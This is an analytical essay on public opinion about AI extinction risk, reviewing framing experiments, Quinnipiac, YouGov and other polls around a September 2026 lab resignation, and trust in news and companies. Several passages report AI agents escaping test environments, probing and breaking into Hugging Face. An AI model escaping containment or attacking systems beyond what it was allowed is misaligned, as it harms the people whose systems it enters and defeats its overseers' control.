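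The team recruited the sample from five commercial online panels, with quotas for different groups, and weighted it by age, sex, region, education and vote in 2024. That is ordinary practice and good enough for a ranking. The sponsors' interests need more attention. The paper came from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and it argues from its first page for mobilizing the public to demand action on AI. Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* says that everyday concerns can create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks in general. The result was not simply convenient for these groups, because they take extinction seriously and it ranked last. But they wanted a better way to reach people than talking about extinction, had argued for concrete messages before presenting the test, and chose the 18 sentences.

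The findings are also limited because the fieldwork took place nine months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Chatbots and teenage suicide had been in the news since August 2025, and focus-group participants kept mentioning the cases of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, but there had been no comparable event related to extinction.

### Who gives the warning, and who hears it

The full extent of that break-in became known partway through another campaign test. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, in late July and in August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen, which shows researchers which sentences gain or lose their support. The script began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covered future catastrophes, and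 ended with proposed regulations.

In July the script cited warnings from the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and future dangers that people had dismissed as fearmongering in July now seemed possible.

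This is suggestive because Trippenbach and colleagues had identified a difficulty, that nobody has experience of an AI catastrophe, and an incident gives people some. It also fits the climate result in which accounts of local disasters raised belief the most. But focus groups are small, and Engagious had no control group and changed more than one thing. The August script also included an open acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing, which did much better. Any of these changes could have made participants more receptive. The rival script, which praised AI, contained promises about health and food that participants did not believe, and a company paid to write for the other side might have found more convincing ones.

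The executives failed as messengers, but the messenger does not always matter. Brodeur and colleagues gave some people a scientist's version of their environmental message and others a journalist's, and it made little difference. However, scientists and journalists are both outside the industry, while an executive who warns about his own product gives people reason to question his motives.

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then took part in a moderated conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report polling the audience before and after the event. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate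 of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, though 61 percent of them did not change their answer.

The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most, raising them by 12 points on average. The 31 with moderate knowledge raised theirs by 10 points, while the estimates of the 32 who had heard a great deal moved by 3. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. All the groups had started from similar estimates, so the gap between them developed during the evening.

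These results can't be treated as typical. People who choose to spend an evening at a talk on human extinction differ from the general public, and their starting estimate was ten times the 5 percent median that AI researchers gave in 2023, though the researchers, unlike the attendees, were not asked to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. There was no control group, the speaker co-wrote the paper, and people who have just listened to him for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The gradient is more interesting than the average. It fits Bernauer and McGrath's explanation that new arguments for climate policy had little effect because people had already heard them all.

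Reading about AI safety also had little effect on AI experts' views. In a survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), experts read short texts on AI safety and liked an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell best. Afterwards they were slightly more inclined to say that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

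Videos probably reach more newcomers than any book talk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that groups that fear AI could escape human control now recruit content creators to make such videos. At an event in Berkeley, people who usually post about romance novels or tech tips got advice on explaining rogue AI. View counts for these videos, like clicks on headlines, measure only attention.

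### A factory robot in two frames

An experiment on collaborative robots, a much less dangerous technology that shares a workspace with factory employees, shows how easily researchers can mistake a reaction to an article for a change of mind. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) had 1,151 German adults, matched to the workforce by age and sex, each read one of six invented newspaper articles about safety, job security or workers' autonomy. The positive and negative versions mirrored each other. For example, one said serious injuries would fall by 30 percent, and the other said they would rise by 30 percent.

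The frame strongly affected how readers rated the items on seven of eight scales, above all on whether they were positive or negative and whether they were reassuring or frightening. It made no difference to how interesting readers found them. Frightening headlines did not attract more readers in Upworthy's tests either.

Opinions of the robots themselves changed far less. On scales that run to 100, readers of the positive items rated the benefits 2.0 points higher than readers of the negative ones (about 0.11 standard deviations) and the overall value 3.2 points higher (about 0.16). Perceived risk changed most, by 5.6 points (about 0.31). According to the paper's text, the negative items raised perceived risk, but its printed averages run the other way, probably because the numbers are scores for safety. The framing also changed how people's views of risks and benefits were related. After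 a negative item, people who saw high risks rated the benefits lower, while after a positive item the two judgments were independent.

German workers can picture being injured by a robot arm, and such an injury is far less severe than human extinction, so these numbers don't show how much an extinction story changes beliefs. But the gap between people's ratings of a message and their views on its subject should carry over. A test that asks people whether an article on AI was frightening, convincing or compelling, as campaign tests often do, is likely to find much larger effects than one that asks them afterwards about AI itself.

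### The tests side by side

| Test | Frame | Sample | Outcome | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Catastrophic headlines, against none | 10,800, US and UK | Belief that AI could cause a catastrophe; ratings of present harms | Up 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale; no consistent loss | Same survey |
| Johanna | Catastrophic article, fearful, hopeful or mixed, against none | 1,200, US | Perceived risk; support for a federal regulator | Fear raised risk most; all three raised support | Same survey |
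| Battiston and colleagues | Economic statement, pessimistic, balanced or optimistic, against none | 11,418, US, Germany and Italy | Wish for politicians to intervene | Up 6.7 points, up 4.0, down 2.6 | Same survey |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Environmental harm or benefit | 2,142, US | Support for regulation | Up after harm, down after benefit; messenger made little difference | Same survey |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Six themes against one another | 1,063, US | Most and least compelling message | Jobs highest, extinction lowest | Choice on the spot, no before and after |
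| Engagious | Executives' warnings, then the Hugging Face break-in | Focus groups, US | Whether catastrophe seemed plausible | Break-in persuaded conservatives, executives did not | During the session |
| Kestin and Soares | Catastrophic talk with counterarguments | 89 at Harvard, no control group | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Up 6 points, mostly among newcomers | About an hour |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Texts on AI safety | AI experts | Concern about catastrophic risk | None that chance could not explain | Same survey |
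| Brauner and colleagues | Factory robots, positive or negative | 1,151, Germany | Rating of the article; perceived risk, benefit and value | Large on the article, small on the robots | Same survey |

The last column is the weakest part of this research, since a newspaper that wants to inform its readers cares what they believe next month. The results in the effects column also can't all be compared with each other, because they include gains in points, places in a ranking and reactions from focus groups. Only the first four rows and the last row compare what randomly chosen groups thought about the subject afterwards.

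### Worried people want rules, but does worry make them want rules?

Many surveys find that people who see AI as dangerous support regulating it. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2023 survey answers from 1,099 American adults. After controlling for age, income, politics and trust in governments, companies and the technology, they found that people one standard deviation above average in perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing AI development and 0.59 more supportive of banning some advanced AI.

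These strong links are correlations from a survey in which nobody received a message, so they don't show that frightening people will produce support for a ban. A person who distrusts technology in general will tend to call AI risky and want it banned, and a person who already favors a ban has a reason to call AI risky. Bullock and colleagues' measure of perceived risk also covered more than extinction. It averaged four questions, three of which were about harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations. Extinction got the lowest agreement of the four, just below the middle of the scale.

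Even if worry caused all of the difference in support for slowing down, a single message could raise support only a little. If an article raised perceived risk by a fifth of a standard deviation, multiplying by 0.49 gives about a tenth of a standard deviation more support. The large correlation reflects the difference between people who are very worried and people who are hardly worried at all, and one article does not move anyone from one group to the other.

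Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, reported both experimental and correlational evidence. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, with the features of each proposal chosen at random. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation had a 12-point advantage. Because the features were random, this result is causal, but the experiment varied only the proposals. The survey also found that people who see AI as risky prefer safety even more strongly, but this is a correlation, like Bullock's.

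Left-right ideology made no difference to support for regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven countries. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found that it did in Germany, using a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people. The researchers built a Bayesian network, a map of the answers that remain related once the others are taken into account. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on how people voted and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The network's arrows look like causes, but the researchers had restricted in advance which way some of them could point.

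In July, Engagious found that participants backed all six policies in the script, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This suggests that support for rules doesn't have to start with fear of catastrophe. Conservatives disliked the phrase "more regulation" but accepted the specific measures.

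## What changed after the warnings of September 2026?

The experiments on AI messages showed people a headline or an article in a survey and questioned them minutes later. In September 2026, a warning about extinction spread through the ordinary news, and within a week pollsters were asking Americans about AI. They found a lot of worry, as there had been before the warning. Americans answered the best repeated question, from Quinnipiac University, almost the same way in September as in March. Concern that AI will end humanity had risen by 19 points among liberals, though over three years rather than one month, and had not risen among conservatives. Large majorities wanted rules for AI companies, as they had in the spring. In early June, few voters ranked AI among their top issues, and no later poll seems to have repeated that question.

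### From a resignation to a call for a slowdown

Jacob Coxon, 27, worked on the first stage of training language models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On Tuesday, September 8, he announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that his argument was narrower than most summaries of it. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers who see the danger carry on because they fear a rival will move faster. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to take such a risk.

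The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, and he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Two more of the company's safety researchers backed Coxon's account. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that Coxon had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by making its products sound powerful.

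By Wednesday Coxon's post had more than 115 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about 1 million in two days. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that Coxon had reached more than 100 million people overnight. That overstates the post's reach, because one person can account for several views and a view only means that the post appeared on a screen. Many of those people also live outside the United States.

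Politicians reacted within about two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Then Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay asking the leading American companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. President Trump played down the fears. Of the messages the public heard that week, Coxon's warned of catastrophe without offering anything readers could do about it, and Amodei's proposed a remedy that only companies and governments could put into effect.

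### What happened after the warning of 2023

The closest precedent is the extinction statement of May 2023. YouGov (2023) had been asking Britons since 2016 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share picking robots or AI was 5 percent in 2016, 7 percent in February 2022 and 17 percent shortly after the statement. No other cause gained in the 15 months between the last two figures. AI still came well behind nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (38 percent) and pandemics (29 percent).

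Britons ranked AI higher among the possible causes of extinction, but the share who thought extinction was likely in their own lifetime stayed at around one in ten. Sixty-four percent wanted the government to have realistic contingency plans for AI, 20 points more than a year earlier.

ChatGPT was also released in the 15 months between the two British polls, so the statement can't be the cause of the whole rise. American polls were taken closer together and suggest a small effect or none. In April 2023, weeks before the statement, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. In November, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question, and 43 percent were.

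Broader unease about AI did rise in 2023, when the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life reached 52 percent, up from 38 percent in 2022 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, and was 52 percent in late June 2026, after three years of further warnings. It is still rising among adults under 30. Overall, concern appears to have jumped once, around the time most people first encountered a chatbot, and then levelled off.

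### Questions asked in the same words

The warnings of September 2026 make a weak natural experiment, which is an event that researchers did not arrange but can study as if they had, usually by comparing people it reached with people it missed. The warnings went out to everybody at once, and people who ignored them probably differ in other ways from people who followed them. Researchers can still compare polls from before and after the warnings, but only if the polls asked the same question, and Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare.

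Two Quinnipiac University polls come closest to a before-and-after comparison. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, reports that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their "day-to-day lives", while 34 percent expected more good than harm. In a poll released under the same title on September 30, the shares were 53 and 34 percent. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the change in the share expecting more harm lies between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3, so a large rise is very unlikely. The larger increase came earlier, from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026.

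The phrase "day-to-day lives" weakens this question, because someone who became convinced in September that AI might kill everybody within ten years could still find it handy for recipes and answer as before. The result is good evidence that the warnings did not worsen the general mood about AI, but it is a poor guide to whether people believe AI could cause extinction.

The relevant measure of that belief is YouGov's question about the end of the human race, which it has asked repeatedly in the United States since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 percent of liberals in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 percent. The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be chance, even with the wide margins of a subgroup. But the comparison spans three years, and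 concern also rose during that time without an event on the scale of Coxon's resignation, from 37 percent of all respondents in March 2025 to 43 percent that June (YouGov, 2025).

| Question | Pollster | Before | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac, US | 55% (March 2026) | 53% | −2 points in six months |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals | YouGov, US | 42% (2023) | 61% | +19 points in three years |
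| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives | YouGov, US | 45% (2023) | 44% | −1 point in three years |

Other evidence from YouGov points to a recent rise in worry, though the rise may have started before September 8. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll of September 18 to 21, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the week of the warnings. In one of YouGov's American series, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, then was nearly unchanged at 46 percent at the start of April 2026 (YouGov 2026). Asking that question again would be a good test of whether opinion shifted in September, because the earlier plateau is clear.

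### Numbers that only look like a trend

In May 2026, YouGov reported that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll from late September in which the figure was 64 percent. Compared directly, the two polls suggest that a week of talk about human extinction made Americans less worried about AI.

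A third poll shows why they don't. YouGov (2026) found 63 percent in late July, down from 71 percent when it asked about the same subject in May. The three possible answers add up to 100 percent in May but only 89 percent in July, so about 11 percent of people in July gave no opinion. If they are left out, the July shares become 71, 27 and 2 percent, the same as in May.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | None of these | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
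|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, July 25–27 | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The same correction leaves AP-NORC's figure 6 points lower than YouGov's. AP-NORC draws its sample from a panel that NORC recruits at random, while YouGov weights a panel of volunteers, and the two worded their questions differently. Four times as many people told AP-NORC as told YouGov that AI was moving too slowly. Any of these differences could explain the 6-point gap, so the comparison is not reliable evidence about the warnings. The match between May and July is more informative. It suggests that the Hugging Face break-in had not yet changed opinion about the pace of AI by the end of July, when many people had still not heard of it.

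Questions about extinction vary even more. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is 30 points above YouGov's figure for June 2025, but YouGov asks whether AI *will cause* the end of the human race. People can survive a threat, so someone might easily worry about the first possibility and not the second. In early 2026 YouGov also asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41 percent were concerned, some of them presumably about nuclear weapons.

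Politico commissioned the most widely quoted poll of the month. The firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15, days after Coxon's post. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent moderate. These add up to 63 percent, which the coverage rounded up to two thirds. The 37 percent in the top two groups is not directly comparable with the 27 percent who thought extinction from AI likely in a poll from May and June, because that poll covered registered voters rather than all adults, and "likely" is not the same as "significant".

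The coverage also misstated what had been measured. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) has a headline about an emotion, but the Politico poll it reports asked how large people thought a risk was. When YouGov let Americans choose any number of feelings about AI in the spring, 23 percent chose "scared", 47 percent "concerned" and 54 percent "cautious". The article also gives no earlier figure to support the word "now" in its headline.

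### Liberals moved and conservatives did not

In 2023, conservatives were 3 points more likely than liberals to worry that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, liberals were 17 points more likely than conservatives to worry about this, a large change in three years. The new gap is about half the 32-point gap between left and right that the Reuters Institute found on climate change in 2022.

Most of the partisan gap in concern about AI probably predates Coxon. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned about AI, a gap of 21 points. In YouGov's poll of September 18 to 21, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The questions were worded differently, but the 24-point gap between the parties is about the same size. The gap is smaller when people who were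 "somewhat concerned" are included, and large majorities of both parties were at least that concerned in March, 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans.

Politico's poll supports this milder reading. Seventy percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. On the pace of development, the gap between the parties was 9 points in YouGov's May poll, 12 in its July poll and about 25 in AP-NORC's. The wider gap in AP-NORC's poll could mean that the warnings divided people, or it could be another difference between pollsters.

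Party cues are a plausible cause, as they were with climate change. Trump has made AI development an economic priority and dismissed warnings about extinction, which gives Republicans who take cues from him a reason to worry less than the news would suggest, and liberals who distrust him a reason to worry more. But Cruz's alarm gave Republicans a contrary cue in the same week, and voters don't yet associate the issue with either party. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trust neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. In March Trump's approach had not yet been tested by a warning on this scale, so YouGov's next repeat of its question will show whether conservatives' views stayed the same through September or shifted a little afterwards.

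### Belief without priority

The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Twenty-seven percent said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 25 percent of all voters thought extinction likely and did not rank AI as a top issue.

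That leaves about 2 percent who both expected extinction and chose AI. More than nine in ten of the people who expected extinction chose two other issues. Most of the voters who chose AI did not expect extinction, and presumably had jobs, children or electricity bills in mind.

One explanation is that many people had never thought about extinction from AI before the pollster raised it, and an answer given on the spot can be sincere and still have no influence on how someone votes. Another, from Jain, is that danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and then opinion moves fast. He points out that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular for years, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to shift opinion on AI, too.

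No later poll seems to have repeated The Argument's question, so it is unclear whether AI's 6 percent grew after September. Eight in ten people told AP-NORC that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. These answers can't substitute for The Argument's question, because people did not have to rank AI against rent or health care.

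Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota who took part in AP-NORC's poll, shows that one person can worry about both present harm and catastrophe. His main worry was losing his job to driverless trucks, but he also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill almost everybody, and said of AI that "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". In Witte's terms, he sees a severe threat and feels he has no efficacy.

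### What else was happening

Lichtenberg attributes the size of the reaction to timing. Scientists and engineers more senior than Coxon had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, including Geoffrey Hinton when he left Google. He argues that the public's view of the industry had changed, above all because of data centers, the huge buildings full of computers that AI runs on.

Opposition to data centers became a majority view in February and March 2026. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 percent of Americans opposed building one in their own community. Among opponents, 72 percent cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise, which are local concerns rather than fears about AI's danger to humanity. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. During the summer, the governors of Texas and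 Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to restrict it. People who already resent a company may more easily believe that its product is dangerous.

But Sharma's resignation in February came just as opinion on data centers turned, and it drew about a hundredth of Coxon's audience. Resentment alone was evidently not enough to spread a warning widely. Lichtenberg also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, and so spreads further. An early push from the right accounts can start one. True and false warnings can both spread this way, so Coxon's reach is not evidence of whether he is right.

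Among the alternative explanations for the poll's results on extinction, the July break-ins fit best. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems. In the same month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing development. On September 2, before Coxon resigned, Congressman Greg Casar (2026) told Amodei in a letter that his reply to an earlier letter about the incidents was insufficient. On the day Politico published its poll, The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the attack. The people Public First polled that week could have been reacting to the resignation, the break-ins or both.

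Fear for jobs rose well before September. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, and the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points. Gallup (2026) found a smaller rise, from 73 to 79 percent, in the share who think AI will cut the number of US jobs over ten years, but among adults under 30 the rise was 13 points. Fear for jobs is therefore a better candidate than fear of extinction to explain why views of AI in general became more negative, though the fact that job fears and negative views rose together does not prove that either caused the other.

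Surveying the same people again could help to separate these causes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 Americans between June 16 and July 19, of whom 1,241 had also taken part in February and March, and repeated some of its questions about AI. The second round ended seven weeks before Coxon's post. If the center interviews the same people again, it can see whether those who changed their minds were already worried about jobs or had seen the warnings.

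### Rules, votes and bills

In September, people agreed more on the need for AI rules than on how far the rules should go. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9 percent were opposed. Even if every opponent were a Republican, about seven in ten Republicans would not be opposed, since Republicans make up about a third of adults. Ninety-one percent thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI.

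Support for halting AI development depends on the options a poll offers. When Public First offered two positions, 48 percent preferred to pause development and 31 percent preferred to continue. Among Harris voters, 58 percent favored the pause, compared with 44 percent of Trump voters. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 percent chose to slow down and 30 percent wanted to stop until somebody can evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

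The warnings probably didn't create much of this support. In March, 74 percent of Americans already thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69 percent a year before, and in YouGov's spring poll 75 percent wanted more regulation, so support had little room to grow. The warnings may have done more to convince politicians that the support existed than to increase it.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centers had become prominent in major races as the vote approached. People oppose data centers mostly because of electricity costs and water use, so this part of the campaign was about present harms rather than extinction. In early June, 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues. Unless that share had grown a lot by November, the September warnings probably decided few votes.

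Members of Congress have moved further on catastrophic risk than voters seem to have asked them to. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but it has not become law. By early December there were three milder proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, though 86 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they wanted something close to that. Any of these bills would need the signature of Trump, who opposes slowing AI development.

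A lawmaker who votes against these bills would be opposing something most of her voters favor, but few of them will hold it against her if AI still ranks as low among their concerns as it did in June. She would probably lose more support by voting for a data center on the edge of town.

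## Does alarm about AI cost trust?

Trust in the news, in AI companies and in the US government's ability to regulate AI was low before the warnings of September 2026, and no poll shows that the warnings lowered it further. They may still reduce trust later. Critics already describe them as advertising, and columnists have begun to mock them. Studies of tornado warnings differ on how much false alarms damage credibility. Studies of scientific forecasts suggest that stating the odds, or a range, does little harm to trust and sometimes increases it. None of these studies were about AI.

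### The newspaper, the messenger and the regulator

A reader can trust or distrust the newspaper that prints a warning, the person who gives it, and the institutions that would have to act on it. If she distrusts the newspaper, she may doubt that the Hugging Face break-in happened as reported. If she trusts the newspaper but not the executive it quotes, she will accept the facts and reject his forecast. If she believes both but thinks the government can't regulate AI, she will see the danger but no way to address it.

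Pollsters ask about news, businesses and federal information separately and in different words. The latest figure for news comes from the 2026 *Digital News Report*, which the University of Oxford summarized in June. The Next Web (2026) reported two results from a Pew Research Center poll of Americans in February. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) repeats a yearly question about businesses. AP-NORC (2026) published a study of trust in federal information on September 9, the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, so its interviews must have taken place before the post. Only the Quinnipiac University Poll was conducted after the warnings.

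| Trust in | Latest level | Earlier level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, in 48 countries | 37% trust it | Lowest since the series began in 2015 | University of Oxford |
| Leaders of AI companies, US | 24% a lot or some, 74% little or none | None given | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Businesses to use AI responsibly, US | 27% a lot or some | 31% in 2025 | Gallup |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% little or no confidence | None given | The Next Web, on Pew's poll |
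| US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% little or no confidence | None given | The Next Web, on Pew's poll |
| Information from US federal agencies | 44% at least moderate (Republicans 49%, Democrats 41%) | Republicans 26%, Democrats 72% in 2024 | AP-NORC |

Trust in news fell in 29 of the 48 countries, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru. These results were published in June, so the September warnings can't explain the fall, and AI coverage rarely mentioned extinction through 2024. The question is also about news in general, so the answers don't show whether readers believe what their newspapers say about AI. Constructive stories, one possible remedy, have not reliably raised trust in the outlets that publish them.

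Distrust of AI companies is deeper. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45 percent of Americans had no trust at all in the companies' leaders, and 3 percent had a lot. Gallup found that among adults under 30, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent in a year, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. But trust among all adults had been improving in the years after the extinction statement of May 2023, and it was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. This suggests that such a warning need not do lasting damage, though Gallup asked about businesses of every kind, most of which use AI rather than develop it.

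Americans' trust in government depends heavily on party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. AP-NORC's figures show a larger reversal, which suggests that the main cause is who holds the presidency. Fear of extinction had also grown most among liberals by September, so many of the most frightened Americans probably have little faith in the government that would have to protect them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments most to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more skeptical.

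There is less evidence on AI and trust in scientists. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, published it. For guidance on AI safety, respondents trusted sources including university researchers, international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. People who knew least about what AI can already do trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers.

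Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to see AI as very or extremely risky for society (49 and 47 percent), but they differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. The parties can therefore react differently to a warning because of who gives it, even when they agree about the danger.

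Losing trust is not always bad. A reader who trusts OpenAI less after learning of its lapse in monitoring before the July attack is better informed. It would be worse if distrust spread from executives to the university researchers and reporters who check their claims.

### Can a sincere warning also be an advertisement?

When he resigned, Coxon anticipated one criticism by writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." Most of the critics who answered him in autumn 2026 could make their case without showing that it was one.

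Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that an honest warning can also help sell a product. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering going public at enormous valuations. Investors who pay such prices must believe the technology is very powerful, and warnings that it could end civilization make it sound that way. Customers may also conclude that it can handle everyday tasks such as work emails.

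Natasha Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, that whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is "highly convenient" for avoiding harms that people already know about. She also found the timing suspicious, because the warnings came as opposition to data centers was growing and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

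Serazio's own research slightly weakens the argument that fear sells AI. He studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. His examples include AI organizing book clubs and writing children's fan letters. If fear of extinction sold AI to households, some advertisers would probably try it. Fear might work better on investors, but Lennard acknowledged that AI stocks had fallen during the warnings. That fall is the opposite of what the theory predicts, though share prices can move over a few days for many reasons.

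The timing argument is also uncertain. The warnings followed the July break-ins as closely as they followed the protests, and they began with an employee's resignation rather than a company announcement. Executives may still have found the subject useful once it was in the news.

Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, mainly blamed the press, accusing it of repeating an unsubstantiated claim for clicks. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), he argued that doomsday talk benefits the industry by exaggerating what its software can do, preparing the way for laws that protect the big companies, distancing executives from their bad decisions, and distracting from the collapse of ordinary regulation.

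Parts of Bode's case are weak. He dismissed Coxon as someone who had spent only four months at Anthropic, but Coxon had worked at OpenAI before that. Bode also treated the warnings as claims that software has become sentient. The danger does not depend on sentience, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did damage whether or not they were aware of anything. Bode himself accepts that people could use AI agents to develop biological weapons or attack an energy grid. His criticism of reporters who repeated alarming claims without asking for evidence is stronger.

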